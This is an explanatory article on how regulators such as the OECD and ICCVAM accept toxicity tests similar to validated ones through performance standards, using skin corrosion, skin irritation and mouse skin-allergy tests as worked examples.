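# Performance standards for accepting similar toxicity test methods without full revalidation

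## Why similar toxicity tests have a shorter route to acceptance

In chemical safety testing, a performance standard is a set of requirements that lets regulators accept a new toxicity test because it closely resembles one that has already passed a full scientific evaluation. The standard specifies which features the new test must share with the old one, which chemicals the developer must try it on, and how accurate and repeatable its results must be. A developer who can show all this needs only a short comparison study, while the original test may have needed years of work in several laboratories. Toxicologists call these new tests "me-too" tests. People who test the capabilities of AI systems now face the same problem of how to replace one test with another without starting again from nothing.

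Three bodies did most to shape the procedure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes test methods, called Test Guidelines, whose results its member countries accept from one another. The Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) reviews new test methods for the US federal agencies that use or produce toxicity data. The European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods (ECVAM), part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has done similar work for the European Union. An alternative method is one that replaces laboratory animals, uses fewer of them or hurts them less.

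### What a toxicity test consists of

The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005) defines a test method broadly, as an experimental system that yields information about a substance, from its chemical properties to its harmful effects. The system may use rabbits, water fleas or cultured cells.

For example, the traditional test for skin corrosion, which is irreversible damage to the skin, puts the substance on a rabbit. A newer test puts it on reconstructed human epidermis, a layered tissue grown from human cells. After a set time, the technician rinses the tissue and adds a dye that living cells convert. The amount of converted dye shows how many cells survived. The result is a percentage of the survival in untreated tissue, such as 40%.

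A regulator needs to know whether a substance must carry a "corrosive" label when it goes on the market, and a measurement of 40% isn't enough to decide that. The method must therefore include a fixed rule that turns the measurement into a classification, which toxicologists call the prediction model. Under one real rule, roughly stated, a chemical is corrosive if survival after three minutes' exposure is below 50% of the untreated control. Hartung, in *Validation and quality control of replacement alternatives*, distinguishes a test from a model by whether it includes a way to derive the result.

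### Sensitivity, specificity and reproducibility

Suppose a laboratory tries a test on 12 chemicals known to be hazardous and 8 known to be harmless. The result is positive for 9 of the hazardous chemicals and negative for 7 of the harmless ones.

- Sensitivity is the share of hazardous chemicals with a positive result: 9/12, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless chemicals with a negative result: 7/8, or 87.5%.
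- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 16/20, or 80%.

Accuracy is the least informative of these measures because it depends on the mix of chemicals tested. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the same test would correctly classify 3 + 14 = 17 chemicals in a set of 4 hazardous and 16 harmless ones. Its accuracy rises to 85% even though the test is no better.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. In its 2004 *Recommended Performance Standards for In Vitro Test Methods for Skin Corrosion*, ICCVAM noted that low specificity leads to needlessly severe labels but does not reduce human protection. Low sensitivity means that hazards are missed. How much that matters depends on what testing follows. These corrosion tests were screening tests followed by an animal test, so a corrosive they missed would be detected on the first animal.

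The "known" hazard used to judge a new test usually comes from animal tests, which are an imperfect guide to people. For example, the local lymph node assay is a skin allergy test on mice that its sponsors proposed as a replacement for older tests on guinea pigs. According to the OECD, it agreed with the guinea pig results for 86% of chemicals, but the mouse test and the guinea pig tests each agreed with human results only 72% of the time. So when a new test contradicts a guinea pig test, either result may be wrong. Animal results often serve as the reference anyway because good human data are scarce, especially for harmless substances.

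Reproducibility is separate from accuracy, because a test can miss the same three poisons in every run at every laboratory. Within-laboratory reproducibility is the share of chemicals for which repeated runs in one laboratory give the same verdict. Between-laboratory reproducibility is the share for which different laboratories reach the same verdict with the same protocol. If our laboratory runs each of the 20 chemicals three times and gets three matching verdicts for 18 of them, the within-laboratory figure is 90%. If three laboratories agree with one another on 16, the between-laboratory figure is 80%.

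### What full validation demands

Validating a test method means establishing that it is reliable (it gives the same results again) and relevant (the results bear on the harm in question) for a stated purpose. An OECD workshop in Solna, Sweden, agreed on the principles of validation in 1996, and the OECD's guidance builds on them. The developer must explain why the test is needed and how what it measures relates to the toxic effect. The protocol must be public, include the decision rule, and be detailed enough for a stranger to follow. The method also needs data on reproducibility and results for reference chemicals that represent the substances it is meant to test. All the data must be open to expert review and should ideally come from work done under good laboratory practice, a set of rules on record-keeping and quality assurance.

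In practice, validation begins with a small "prevalidation" study to refine the protocol, involving at least one laboratory besides the developer's. The OECD includes this step because experience has shown that tests that do well when their developers run them, or on a narrow range of chemicals, may not do as well in a validation study. A formal study follows, often in three or four laboratories, with acceptance criteria set beforehand and managers who have no financial stake in the outcome.

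The testing is normally blind. Someone independent codes the chemicals so that no technician knows what result to expect. The OECD suggests giving laboratories sealed envelopes of safety data for emergencies and requiring a written explanation for each one opened. Finally, independent experts review the whole file. For the mouse allergy test, ICCVAM convened a panel of thirteen, who asked for original data and further statistical analyses before holding a public meeting.

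Full validation is slow. In prevalidation, two to three laboratories tried three candidate tests for skin corrosion on 50 coded chemicals. ECVAM's experts then took almost a year to select and obtain 60 new chemicals with good rabbit data for the formal study. The laboratories tested these in 1996 and 1997, the results appeared in 1998, and the European Union adopted two of the tests in 2000. Validation in ecotoxicology can take even longer. A reproduction test on water fleas went through a pilot with 36 laboratories in 1992 and a final trial with 48 laboratories in 1994, and the OECD adopted the guideline in 1998.

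### Why not repeat all of it

Suppose a second company grows a skin tissue much like the first one and wants regulators to accept it for the same purpose. Regulators already know most of what a full validation would show, because the link between cell death and corrosion and the rabbit data on the 60 chemicals don't change with the brand of tissue. The much smaller question that remains is whether this tissue, with this protocol, behaves like the first one.

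Repeating validation studies can use animals as well as time. If the method uses mice, each additional study uses more of them. Even if it doesn't, researchers may consider new animal experiments to fill gaps in the reference data. The OECD warns that including too many laboratories in a study can raise costs and the number of animals used without improving the science.

Governments accepted this sort of reasoning for test results long before they applied it to test methods. Under Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), which rests on a 1981 OECD Council decision, safety data produced in one adhering country under Test Guidelines and good laboratory practice are accepted in the others, so a manufacturer need not repeat animal tests for each market. Data from a similar method qualify only once the OECD has reviewed and adopted that method too. NICEATM's *Episkin, EpiDerm, and Rat Skin Transcutaneous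 Electrical Resistance* (2001), a review by the US centre that administers ICCVAM, describes ICCVAM's faster procedure for methods that other countries have already validated and adopted, which is meant to avoid duplicated effort and needless delay.

Another reason is less obvious but may have mattered most historically. If a test is validated for only one product, it can't be run once that product is discontinued. ECVAM's corrosion study included two commercial skin tissues, Skin² and EPISKIN. The maker of Skin² stopped production in October 1996, while the study was still under way. EPISKIN passed, but it also became unavailable in this period, which the OECD attributes to the producers' marketing decisions. Europe then had a scientifically valid test but no tissue on the market to run it with.

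### The catch-up study of EpiDerm

Another human skin tissue, EpiDerm, had been on sale since 1992. BASF, Huntingdon Life Sciences and ZEBET (the German government's centre for alternatives to animal experiments), which had tested Skin² for ECVAM, then studied whether EpiDerm could be used to test for skin corrosivity. *The ECVAM prevalidation study on the use of EpiDerm for skin corrosivity testing* (Liebsch et al., 2000) reports the results. Although the title calls the work a prevalidation study, the OECD calls it a "catch-up" validation, meaning a study that brings a similar test up to the status of one already validated.

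The team first adapted the protocol and the prediction model using 50 chemicals, 25 corrosive and 25 non-corrosive, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the 60 in ECVAM's formal study. Three laboratories then ran a blind trial on a representative subset of those 60. This order was sensible because it let the team tune the test on one set of chemicals and evaluate it largely on another. It also reused the year of work spent selecting chemicals.

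The first prediction model used only a three-minute exposure. It produced no false positives but missed more than a quarter of the corrosive chemicals, too many for a replacement test. The team added a one-hour exposure. They also considered the four-hour exposure from the EPISKIN protocol but dropped it because it did not improve the predictions. The figures below, all measured against rabbit data, come from the OECD's summary of the two studies.

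| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skin², 10-second exposure | 43% | 100% |
| EPISKIN, preferred prediction model | 83% | 80% |
| EpiDerm, 3 minutes only | 72% | 100% |
| EpiDerm, 3 minutes and 1 hour | 88% | 86% |

EpiDerm exceeded the acceptance criteria with both exposures. The organisers had set these criteria in advance, taking into account how much the rabbit results vary. Agreement between laboratories was almost complete. The OECD describes the outcome as almost identical to EPISKIN's, which seems fair. EpiDerm's 88% against EPISKIN's 83% doesn't show that it is the better test, because its figures are based on fewer chemicals.

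The rows for Skin² and for EpiDerm at three minutes show that similar tests can perform differently. Skin², EpiDerm and EPISKIN all use human skin tissue and measure cell death with the same kind of dye. Yet a ten-second exposure made Skin² useless as a replacement for the rabbit test, and EpiDerm needed a second exposure time before it performed like EPISKIN. The EpiDerm work also showed that a chemical the technician hasn't fully rinsed away can act on the dye directly and make dead tissue look alive. Similarity is therefore a good reason to shorten the validation study, but not to skip it.

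### From a practice to a written rule

The EpiDerm team worked before any official body had set out what a catch-up study should contain, but people were already discussing the idea. The OECD cites a short 1997 article for the term "performance standards". Its author, Michael Balls of ECVAM, argued that defined structural and performance criteria would make alternative tests easier to validate and accept. In the United States, ICCVAM had been using the phrase "minimum procedural standards", which covered the features that a copy must share with the original. Regulators need more than that, because a copy can follow every listed procedure and still give wrong results for the chemicals.

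The push to complete the scheme arose because three of the four corrosion tests ICCVAM had recommended by 2002 (EPISKIN, EpiDerm and a membrane test called Corrositex) were proprietary. The US Environmental Protection Agency therefore asked for standards for judging other tests of the same type, as ICCVAM explains in the preface to the standards it issued in May 2004.

By then the committee had a general template. In its 2003 guidelines for people who submit new tests (NIH Publication 03-4508), ICCVAM divided a performance standard into three parts:

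- The essential test method components are the structural, functional and procedural features that the similar method must share with the validated reference method, and they include its quality controls. This is the new name for the minimum procedural standards.
- The reference chemicals are the minimum list of substances on which the developer must test the similar method, a representative subset of those that served to validate the original.
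- The accuracy and reliability values are the results that the similar method should achieve on that list, comparable to those of the original.

Similar tests have a shorter route to acceptance mostly because they are tested on fewer chemicals. The formal corrosion study used 60. For future similar tests, the experts the OECD consulted on its guideline for skin models settled on 12, six corrosive and six noncorrosive. ICCVAM asked for more, so the number of chemicals was in dispute from the beginning.

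In 2004 Thomas Hartung, then head of ECVAM, and his colleagues proposed a "modular approach" to validation, which sorts the evidence for a test into seven modules: test definition, within-laboratory repeatability and reproducibility, transferability to other laboratories, between-laboratory reproducibility, predictive capacity, applicability domain (the kinds of substance for which the test works) and performance standards. A developer must provide evidence for every module, but may do so in any order and may combine old data with new.

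If validity depends on having the evidence rather than on completing one long procedure in a prescribed sequence, validators can ask which parts of the original test's evidence also apply to a close copy. And because performance standards are a separate module, whoever validates a new kind of test is also expected to provide the standards for judging later tests like it.

The OECD combined these ideas in Guidance Document 34 in August 2005 and has since set out to revise it. Paragraph 41 repeats ICCVAM's three parts almost word for word, which is unsurprising because ICCVAM's chair and executive director were among the experts who worked on the text. Paragraph 42 permits catch-up validation and cites the skin model study as its successful example, but still requires every new or revised method to go through formal peer review and be considered on its own merits.

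Paragraphs 43 and 44 extend the idea from copies of an accepted test to revisions of it. A test system can drift over the years, so the OECD recommends that laboratories monitor their control substances for signs of this. A proposed improvement to an accepted test may need only a limited check against the performance standards, or it may need the same validation as a new test. The OECD leaves this to case-by-case judgement. It wants a new independent peer review for major changes but gives no formula for telling them from minor ones.

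According to paragraph 45, the OECD would not write a Test Guideline that required a unique patented instrument or process, partly because the method should be available to everyone and partly to avoid giving one company a monopoly. With performance standards, the guideline could instead describe the method in general terms, refer to the validated patented version, and set out the standards that any other version, patented or not, would have to meet.

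## Essential components: deciding whether a test is similar enough

A developer may use a performance standard only for a test that is "mechanistically and functionally similar" to the validated reference method. ICCVAM uses this phrase for tests that are based on similar scientific principles and measure or predict the same toxic effect. If a company said its new skin tissue was similar and a competitor disagreed, this definition alone would give the regulator no agreed way to decide. The list of essential components avoids much of this argument because it names features that a reviewer can check.

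Some of the features are structural, such as several layers of living human cells in a skin tissue. Others are functional. For example, the tissue must act as a barrier to noncorrosive substances. Procedural features include how much of the substance the technician applies and how long it stays on the tissue. The list also includes quality controls, which are substances with known effects that the laboratory tests alongside the unknown one to show that the test is working that day.

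It is less clear how similar the tests must be. On a 2004 poster, ICCVAM wrote that a test with the essential components should be based on "the same concepts" as the validated one. In the standard it published that May, it described the tests as "structurally and functionally similar". The OECD adopted the "same concepts" wording. Two tests can share a concept but differ considerably in structure, so the general definitions leave room for dispute, and most cases have to be decided from the detailed lists.

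### Three kinds of corrosion test

ICCVAM's first standard, the one for skin corrosion, covers three kinds of test:

- A membrane barrier test uses no living tissue. The technician puts the substance on a protein gel above an indicator solution and times how long it takes to break through. The reference method is Corrositex.
- A human skin model test measures how many cells in a grown tissue survive the substance. The reference method is EPISKIN.
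- A skin electrical resistance test uses discs of skin from killed rats. Intact skin resists an electric current, and corrosion lowers the resistance.

All three tests predict whether a substance would corrode a rabbit's skin. ICCVAM nevertheless wrote a separate list of components for each, because breaking through a gel, killing cells and lowering electrical resistance are different mechanisms. The developer of a new gel test therefore can't rely on EPISKIN's record.

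The intended use must also match. Roland Roguet of L'Oréal Research pointed out that EPISKIN could separate the fastest-acting corrosives, which the United Nations puts in Packing Group I for transport, from those in Groups II and III. ICCVAM left this ability out of the standard because US transport rules required a test to distinguish all three groups. According to ICCVAM's *Performance Standards for In Vitro Test Methods for Skin Corrosion*, only the membrane tests could do that. A new skin tissue that meets the standard can therefore gain acceptance for telling corrosive substances from noncorrosive ones, but not for assigning corrosives to packing groups.

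The lists of essential components differ in how much of the test they fix. The gel in a membrane test may contain keratin, collagen or a mixture of proteins, and the developer may detect breakthrough by a colour change or by electrical conductivity. But the developer must work out new breakthrough times for each packing group after changing the gel, the indicator or the way substances are sorted. Corrositex needs two time scales because a single scale made weak acids and bases look more corrosive than they were.

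ICCVAM fixes far more in the resistance test. The rats must be 28 to 30 days old, when their hair follicles are dormant. Before starting, the technician measures two discs from each skin and discards the rest of that skin if the resistance is below 10 kilohms. The substance stays on for 24 hours, and the distance between the inner electrode and the skin must stay constant. ICCVAM fixes these details because a substance counts as noncorrosive if the resistance stays above 5 kilohms, and that threshold came from one apparatus and procedure. Moving an electrode can change the reading without any change in the skin. A laboratory that alters the apparatus must therefore recalibrate the threshold with a set of known chemicals.

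### What a new skin tissue must share with EPISKIN

The skin model list falls between these two in strictness. ICCVAM took it from TG 431, the OECD's guideline for such tests. The table separates the main points a developer must follow from those a developer may decide.

| Feature | Fixed | Open to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue structure | Human keratinocytes (the main cells of the outer skin) in several living layers; no bacteria, mycoplasma or fungi | Whether to buy the tissue or grow it; whether to add a supporting layer underneath |
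| Barrier function | A many-layered outer barrier with the lipids needed to slow toxic chemicals; no leakage around it | How to produce such a barrier |
| Application | Two tissues per substance; at least 25 microlitres of liquid per square centimetre; careful rinsing afterwards | Exposure times, from three minutes up to one or four hours |
| Controls | A corrosive and a noncorrosive control in every test; a solvent control if the test uses a solvent | Which chemicals serve as controls; whether to add benchmark chemicals |
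| Viability measurement | A standardised, quantitative method based on a dye that living cells convert | Which dye |
| Prediction model | Cutoffs that the developer has documented and shown to be appropriate | The cutoffs themselves |

Leaving the cutoffs open makes sense, even though they determine the result, because they can't easily be separated from the tissue. Suppose 40% of the cells survive three minutes of exposure. Under the EpiDerm rule the substance is corrosive, because survival is below 50%. Under the EPISKIN rule it isn't corrosive yet, because the three-minute cutoff is 35%, and the technician must check the result after four hours. Forcing EPISKIN's cutoffs on EpiDerm would have made EpiDerm a worse test. ICCVAM instead expects developers to set cutoffs while they optimise the test, try them out in prevalidation and confirm them in a validation study.

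The exposure times show why the list needs procedural features as well as structural ones. Skin² was also a human skin tissue, but it performed poorly because of its ten-second exposure, which is well outside the range in the standard.

The requirement for the barrier is vaguer. The outer layer must resist rapid penetration by a toxic chemical such as the detergent Triton X-100. A developer can measure this resistance as the time the detergent takes to halve cell survival, but the 2004 standard sets no minimum time. Reviewers must therefore judge for themselves whether a barrier that lasts, say, half as long as EPISKIN's is similar enough.

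The corrosive control should produce a low to intermediate response, because an extremely corrosive chemical would destroy even abnormally tough tissue and so wouldn't reveal the problem. The result must fall within a range based on the laboratory's past results, typically two or three standard deviations from the mean. In the Corrositex test, sodium hydroxide pellets should break through the gel in 10.6 to 15.9 minutes, and the laboratory can't accept a run outside that range.

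A scientific advisory panel of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reviewed the draft in October 2003, noted that no authority obliges a laboratory to tell the maker when it finds a faulty batch of commercial tissue, so another laboratory may use the same batch without knowing. The panel wanted makers to compile quality reports and give them to customers. ICCVAM did not add this to the standard and expected the OECD to cover it in advice on good laboratory practice. A laboratory can therefore use the essential components to establish that a tissue's design resembles EPISKIN's, but it still depends on its own controls to check each batch.

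### When an accepted test changes

The question of similarity also comes up when someone wants to improve a test that regulators already accept. Most standards on the OECD's *Performance Standards* list cover "similar or modified" methods together.

Under paragraph 44 of Guidance Document 34, whether a changed test needs full validation or only a limited assessment against the performance standard depends on the number and nature of the changes. Before a change is adopted, it should be evaluated for how it affects the test's performance and how much of the other validation evidence it affects.

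Suppose the maker of a skin model replaces the dye. The rabbit data and the evidence that the tissue has a proper barrier still apply. Only the link between the dye reading and cell survival is in doubt, so a limited assessment seems reasonable. If the maker instead replaces the tissue with a protein gel, little of the earlier evidence besides the rabbit data still applies, and the test needs full validation. Most real changes, including those made to the skin allergy test Epi2SensA, fall between these two, so a fixed formula for deciding similarity would be hard to write.

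When a major change is peer reviewed again, the reviewers should take into account that regulators had already adopted the original test. The OECD adds that anyone deciding on a change should consider the number of animals, feasibility, cost, time and laboratory capacity. These factors don't show whether the modified test is similar to the original, so they are better treated as reasons to accept a little more uncertainty about a useful change.

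ICCVAM is more specific about the resistance test. A laboratory new to the test tries it on 12 calibration chemicals. A developer who substantially changes the protocol, such as by using skin from rats of another age or strain or from another species, must test 24 reference chemicals. Even a change to mouse or human skin could be accepted without full revalidation. This is generous, given how much detail the standard includes about the age of the rats, but defensible because the developer must recalibrate the test and then show comparable results on all 24 chemicals.

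In an August 2003 letter, Manfred Liebsch of ZEBET, the first author of the EpiDerm study, argued that the OECD's 12 chemicals were enough for a new skin model or a modified resistance test, and that ICCVAM's list of 24 amounted to "mandatory re-validation of validated methods". ICCVAM replied that the 24 chemicals applied to the resistance test only after a substantial change, but it kept the requirement for all new skin models.

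Liebsch had some evidence for his confidence. ZEBET had developed a test on the Skin² tissue for phototoxicity, the damage a substance causes in combination with light. Researchers later used the same protocol on EpiDerm, and then successfully on a third tissue, SkinEthic. But Liebsch did not want short lists for every test. He supported ICCVAM's list of 40 chemicals for membrane tests, partly because he considered them "more a 'black box'" than the skin models. This seems right. When scientists better understand why a test works, they can better predict which changes will matter, so they need less evidence to accept a modified version.

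### The mouse test for skin allergy

The local lymph node assay (LLNA) is a harder case because its variants differ in what they measure. It was the first alternative method that ICCVAM evaluated and recommended, according to the overview of ICCVAM's *Recommended Performance Standards* for the test.

A skin allergy develops in two phases. During induction, the immune system first encounters a substance, and white blood cells called lymphocytes multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. During elicitation, a later exposure produces the rash. The LLNA measures only induction. A technician applies the substance to the ears of mice and measures how much the lymphocytes have multiplied in the nodes that drain the ears.

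The test result is the stimulation index, which is cell multiplication in treated mice divided by cell multiplication in mice that received only the solvent. In the traditional test, an index of 3 or more at any dose means the substance is a sensitiser, so it can cause an allergy. For example, if a radioactive label gives a count of 1,400 in treated mice and 400 in the controls, the index is 3.5 and the result is positive.

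NICEATM (2009) announced a performance standard for the test in September of that year and explained that only a modified LLNA with the essential components could use it. ICCVAM's *Essential Test Method Components and Other Validation Considerations for the Murine Local Lymph Node Assay* contains seven:

1. The technician applies the substance to both ears.
2. The laboratory measures the multiplication of lymphocytes in the nodes that drain the ears.
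3. It does so during the induction phase, which usually lasts five to seven days in mice.
4. The highest dose is the greatest soluble concentration that doesn't poison the animal or irritate the skin too much.
5. Every study includes a group that receives only the solvent and, where appropriate, a group that receives a known sensitiser.
6. Each dose group has at least four animals.
7. The laboratory collects data from individual animals or from pooled nodes.

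The last point is hardly a restriction, since it allows both individual and pooled data, and it reflects a disagreement over which is better. With individual data, a laboratory can spot an outlier mouse that has pulled the average index below 3 and hidden a weak sensitiser. Pooling the nodes is simpler and loses less of a very small amount of tissue. The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration required individual data, but most of the results used to validate the original test came from pooled nodes, so ICCVAM could hardly exclude pooling.

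The minimum of four animals was itself a modification of the protocol, which had previously required five. NICEATM announced the updated protocol in the same notice. The change reduced animal use by 20%.

The guidance under the second component gives developers their most important freedom. A modified test may measure cell turnover, cell number or both. The list doesn't require a radioactive label or a cutoff index of 3, although the developer must explain and justify whatever rule replaces that cutoff. The cutoff needs to be flexible because a different measurement can give a different ratio for the same mice. If a colour reaction gives 0.5 for the treated group and 0.2 for the controls, the index is only 2.5, even if the radioactive test would have given 3.5.

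### How the non-radioactive variants reached their guidelines

Three variants avoid the radioactive label. The LLNA: DA estimates the number of cells from their ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The other two use BrdU, which dividing cells take up because it resembles a building block of DNA. The LLNA: BrdU-ELISA uses antibodies to measure the BrdU, and the LLNA: BrdU-FCM uses a flow cytometer to count the cells that contain it.

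| Test | Main evidence for acceptance | OECD guideline |
|---|---|---|
| LLNA with radioactive label | Full evaluation by ICCVAM, 1999 | TG 429 |
| LLNA: DA | Its own ICCVAM evaluation, 2010 | TG 442A |
| LLNA: BrdU-ELISA | Its own ICCVAM evaluation, 2010 | TG 442B |
| LLNA: BrdU-FCM | Korean study under the performance standard, 2012–2015 | TG 442B, as updated |

The biology doesn't support the conclusion that the OECD considered the LLNA: DA and the LLNA: BrdU-ELISA too different from the original LLNA to count as similar. In a text on test methods, the Council of the European Union describes both as modifications of the LLNA and notes that all three tests assess only the induction response. The essential components also allow a laboratory to measure either cell number or cell turnover.

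The order of events explains more. Japan's validation centre had endorsed the LLNA: DA by 2008, according to a table of validated methods in *Alternative methods in toxicology* (Kandárová and Letašiová, 2011). ICCVAM's *Independent Scientific Peer Review Panel Report* (2009) assessed new versions of the mouse test in June 2009, but NICEATM did not announce the finished performance standard until the end of September. ICCVAM published full evaluations of the LLNA: DA in March 2010 (ICCVAM, 2010) and of the LLNA: BrdU-ELISA the same year (ICCVAM, 2010). The OECD's *Skin Sensitization* (2010), the original TG 442B, dates from July 2010 and covers only the ELISA version.

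By the time the standard was ready, these variants were already well advanced in their own reviews, so they did not need a shortcut. This is an inference from the dates, and differences between the protocols may also have played a part. The inference is consistent with a later case. The standard was available in Annex 1 of TG 429 when the Korean Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods began its study of the LLNA: BrdU-FCM in 2012, and the OECD confirms that the study complied with it.

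Even so, the OECD added the new variant to TG 442B rather than TG 429, and the title of *Test No. 442B* now refers to "BrdU-ELISA or –FCM". This makes sense for a laboratory, since the two variants share a label and differ mainly in how the technician detects it. But the LLNA: BrdU-FCM had qualified by comparison with TG 429. Deciding whether a test is similar enough for the short route is therefore separate from deciding which guideline should describe it, and a variant with its own guideline may still be very similar to the original.

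The short route still required committee work. The OECD circulated the peer review report to its national coordinators with the draft guideline in July and December 2017, and they endorsed the report in April 2018, about three years after the study ended.

### Too strict or too loose

A list of essential components can protect the first test's developer if it is too strict, or admit fundamentally different tests if it is too loose. Either could have happened with the LLNA. If ICCVAM had made the radioactive label essential, it would have excluded every non-radioactive variant, however accurate. If it had required only "a test for skin allergy in mice", a developer could have measured the rash from a second exposure and sought acceptance without full revalidation for a test of a different phase of the allergy.

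The corrosion standards exist because most of the accepted tests were proprietary. Troy Seidle of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal rights group, welcomed the standards partly because US agencies could not lawfully require or recommend proprietary tests. The charge that standards protect the first design would be especially serious where that design is a commercial product. In skin corrosion, at least, the guideline did admit competing products. Kandárová and Letašiová, who worked for the maker of EpiDerm, list four human skin models under TG 431 by 2011 (EPISKIN, EpiDerm, SkinEthic and EST-1000), though such a list leaves out any developers who gave up.

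ICCVAM also removed some details that could have favoured the existing tests. The EPA's panel thought that laboratories should choose their own positive controls and that the standard should name none. ICCVAM kept the names because it thought they would help developers, but said they were only examples. John Harbell and Rodger Curren of the Institute for In Vitro Sciences found the reporting requirements too prescriptive, and ICCVAM limited them to what was relevant to each study. Harbell and Curren also wanted firmer criteria for accepting a test run, and ICCVAM added them. A standard can reasonably allow flexibility in materials and reporting while setting strict criteria for whether the test is working.

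Reference chemicals can't replace the essential components, because tests that work in different ways can have similar accuracy. The usual reply to the worry about loose checklists is that the reference chemicals will catch a test that doesn't belong. The EPA's panel went further and concluded that the results obtained under a standard should help to determine whether a test is similar in the first place. But Corrositex, which uses a gel, had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75% on its own reference list, and EPISKIN, which uses living tissue, had 83% and 79% on a different list. Good results therefore can't show that a supposed copy works in the same way as the original, although poor results can show that it behaves differently. If the mechanisms differ, the two tests may give different answers for substances unlike those on the list.

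When ICCVAM's scientific advisory committee discussed the draft in August 2003, it also insisted that developers compare every new test with the original animal results, not just with the validated laboratory test. Otherwise, small differences could add up from one test to the next, with each step looking acceptable and nobody approving the total change. For example, if test B agrees with test A on 90% of chemicals, and test C agrees with test B on 90%, then C may agree with A on only 80%.

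## Reference chemicals: how the list is chosen, protected and revised

A developer whose test has the essential components must next try it on the reference chemicals. The list for skin irritation is a useful example because its compilers had to revise it after only two years, when the legal definition of an irritant changed.

Skin irritation is damage that heals, unlike corrosion. The traditional measure is the Draize test, which toxicologists have used since the 1940s. A technician puts the substance on a rabbit's skin for up to four hours and later scores the redness and swelling from 0 to 4. EPISKIN is also the validated reference method for irritation, but the protocol differs from the one for corrosion. The technician exposes the tissue to the substance for 15 minutes, rinses it and leaves it for 42 hours, so that slight damage can heal and slower damage can appear. The substance is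 an irritant if cell survival is 50% or less of the untreated control.

The OECD first published the standard for similar tests as an annex to *In Vitro Skin Irritation* (2010), known as TG 439. The annex lists ten irritants and ten non-irritants, including isopropanol (rubbing alcohol), cinnamaldehyde (the main flavour of cinnamon) and a 5% solution of potassium hydroxide. It gives each chemical's rabbit score and EPISKIN result, so developers know what results to expect before testing.

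### What each selection criterion is for

ICCVAM's 2003 guidelines set out six criteria that reference chemicals should meet as far as possible. The OECD adopted them in Guidance Document 34 with small changes, such as adding purity to the requirement for a defined structure.

| Criterion | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The chemicals cover the full range of responses | A crude test that reacts only to very strong irritants could pass |
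| Earlier results are consistent, both in the reference method and in animals or people | A new test could lose marks because of an unreliable animal result |
| The list reflects the accuracy of the reference method | The reference method would look better than it is, and similar tests would have to match an inflated figure |
| Each chemical has a well-defined structure and purity | Laboratories could test different mixtures under one name, or an impurity could cause the effect |
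| Each chemical is readily available | Laboratories would have to find substitutes, and their results would be harder to compare |
| No chemical is excessively hazardous or costly to dispose of | The study could endanger technicians or cost more than a small laboratory can afford |

Under the hazard criterion, the skin irritation list is meant to exclude extremely toxic chemicals, such as those that cause cancer or harm reproduction. This probably matters little for irritation, since whether a chemical causes cancer has little bearing on whether it kills skin cells within minutes. The committee that chose chemicals for the original validation study left out gases, aerosols and chemicals that quickly polymerise or react with water. This leaves a clearer gap, because a good result on the list doesn't show how a new tissue would perform with these substances.

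### Consistent results make the list easier

If one rabbit study found that a chemical was an irritant and another found that it wasn't, a negative result from a new test would be right or wrong depending on which study the compilers used. Choosing chemicals with consistent results avoids this problem but excludes many chemicals that are hard to classify in practice. *Human relevance of in vivo and in vitro skin irritation tests* (2024), a review concerned with pesticides, reports that the reproducibility of the Draize test is below 50% for mild and moderate responses, so a substance could be a moderate irritant in one study and a non-irritant in the next. Strict use of the consistency criterion would therefore favour chemicals that are clearly harmless or clearly irritating.

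Suppose a test is right for 95% of clear-cut chemicals and 60% of borderline ones. If 10% of the chemicals on the list are borderline, the test's accuracy on the list will be about 92%. If 40% of the chemicals that companies submit are borderline, its accuracy in use will be 81%.

An easy list raises the measured accuracy of both tests, so it is less of a problem for comparing them than for estimating the accuracy of either. But if the list is so easy that both tests get every chemical right, the comparison can't reveal any difference between them. The list must therefore also reflect the accuracy of the reference method, by including some chemicals that the reference method gets wrong.

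In its first standard for skin irritation, *Performance Standards for Applying Human Skin Models* (2007), ECVAM deliberately included chemicals that EPISKIN had misclassified. The list of 20 chemicals contained two of EPISKIN's false positives and three of its false negatives. EPISKIN's sensitivity on the list was therefore 70% and its specificity 80%, close to the 75% and 81% it achieved on all 58 chemicals in the validation study. ECVAM also included the misclassified chemicals so that a developer might be able to show that a new tissue was better than EPISKIN.

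The two criteria conflict less than they seem to, because a chemical that a method consistently misclassifies can meet both. 1-Bromo-4-chlorobutane had a score of 0 in rabbits, but EPISKIN classified it as an irritant in all three laboratories. Hexyl salicylate was an irritant under the rules of the time, but all three laboratories classified it as a non-irritant.

Laboratories disagreed on the other three misclassified chemicals, so these don't meet the consistency criterion. ECVAM included them anyway. Its own criteria called for chemicals that represented both the reproducibility and the predictive capacity of the validated method, and did not require consistent results. This seems the better approach, because a list containing only consistently misclassified chemicals would have hidden how often EPISKIN's result depended on the laboratory.

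In some cases the rabbit result may be wrong for humans. Di-n-propyl disulphide has a rabbit score of 3, but EPISKIN classified it as a non-irritant. The OECD cites reliable evidence that neither this chemical nor 1-decanol, another irritant on the list, irritates human skin. EPISKIN is made of human cells, so its "false negative" may be correct for humans. Both chemicals stayed on the list as irritants, although the OECD made an allowance for tests that miss them. The compromise is awkward because a new tissue can still be marked down for correctly predicting the human response.

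### Replacing an unavailable chemical

If a supplier stops selling a listed chemical, ICCVAM lets the developer substitute another that has adequate reference data, from the same chemical class if possible. The OECD asks that the substitute have the same class and activity as the original.

A substitute for a reference chemical should match it in both chemical class and activity. Cyclamen aldehyde has a rabbit score of 2.3, the lowest of any irritant on the TG 439 list. Another aldehyde with a score of 4 would belong to the same class but be much easier to detect. Replacing weak irritants with strong ones in this way would make an unchanged test look more sensitive. Matching on activity alone wouldn't be enough either, because a tissue may respond well to aldehydes but poorly to, say, sulphur compounds.

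The requirement for adequate reference data narrows the choice most. Without such data, somebody would have to run a new animal test to find the right answer, which would defeat much of the purpose of an alternative method. TG 439 directs developers primarily to chemicals that EPISKIN's developers and validators had used, so EPISKIN's result for the substitute is also already known.

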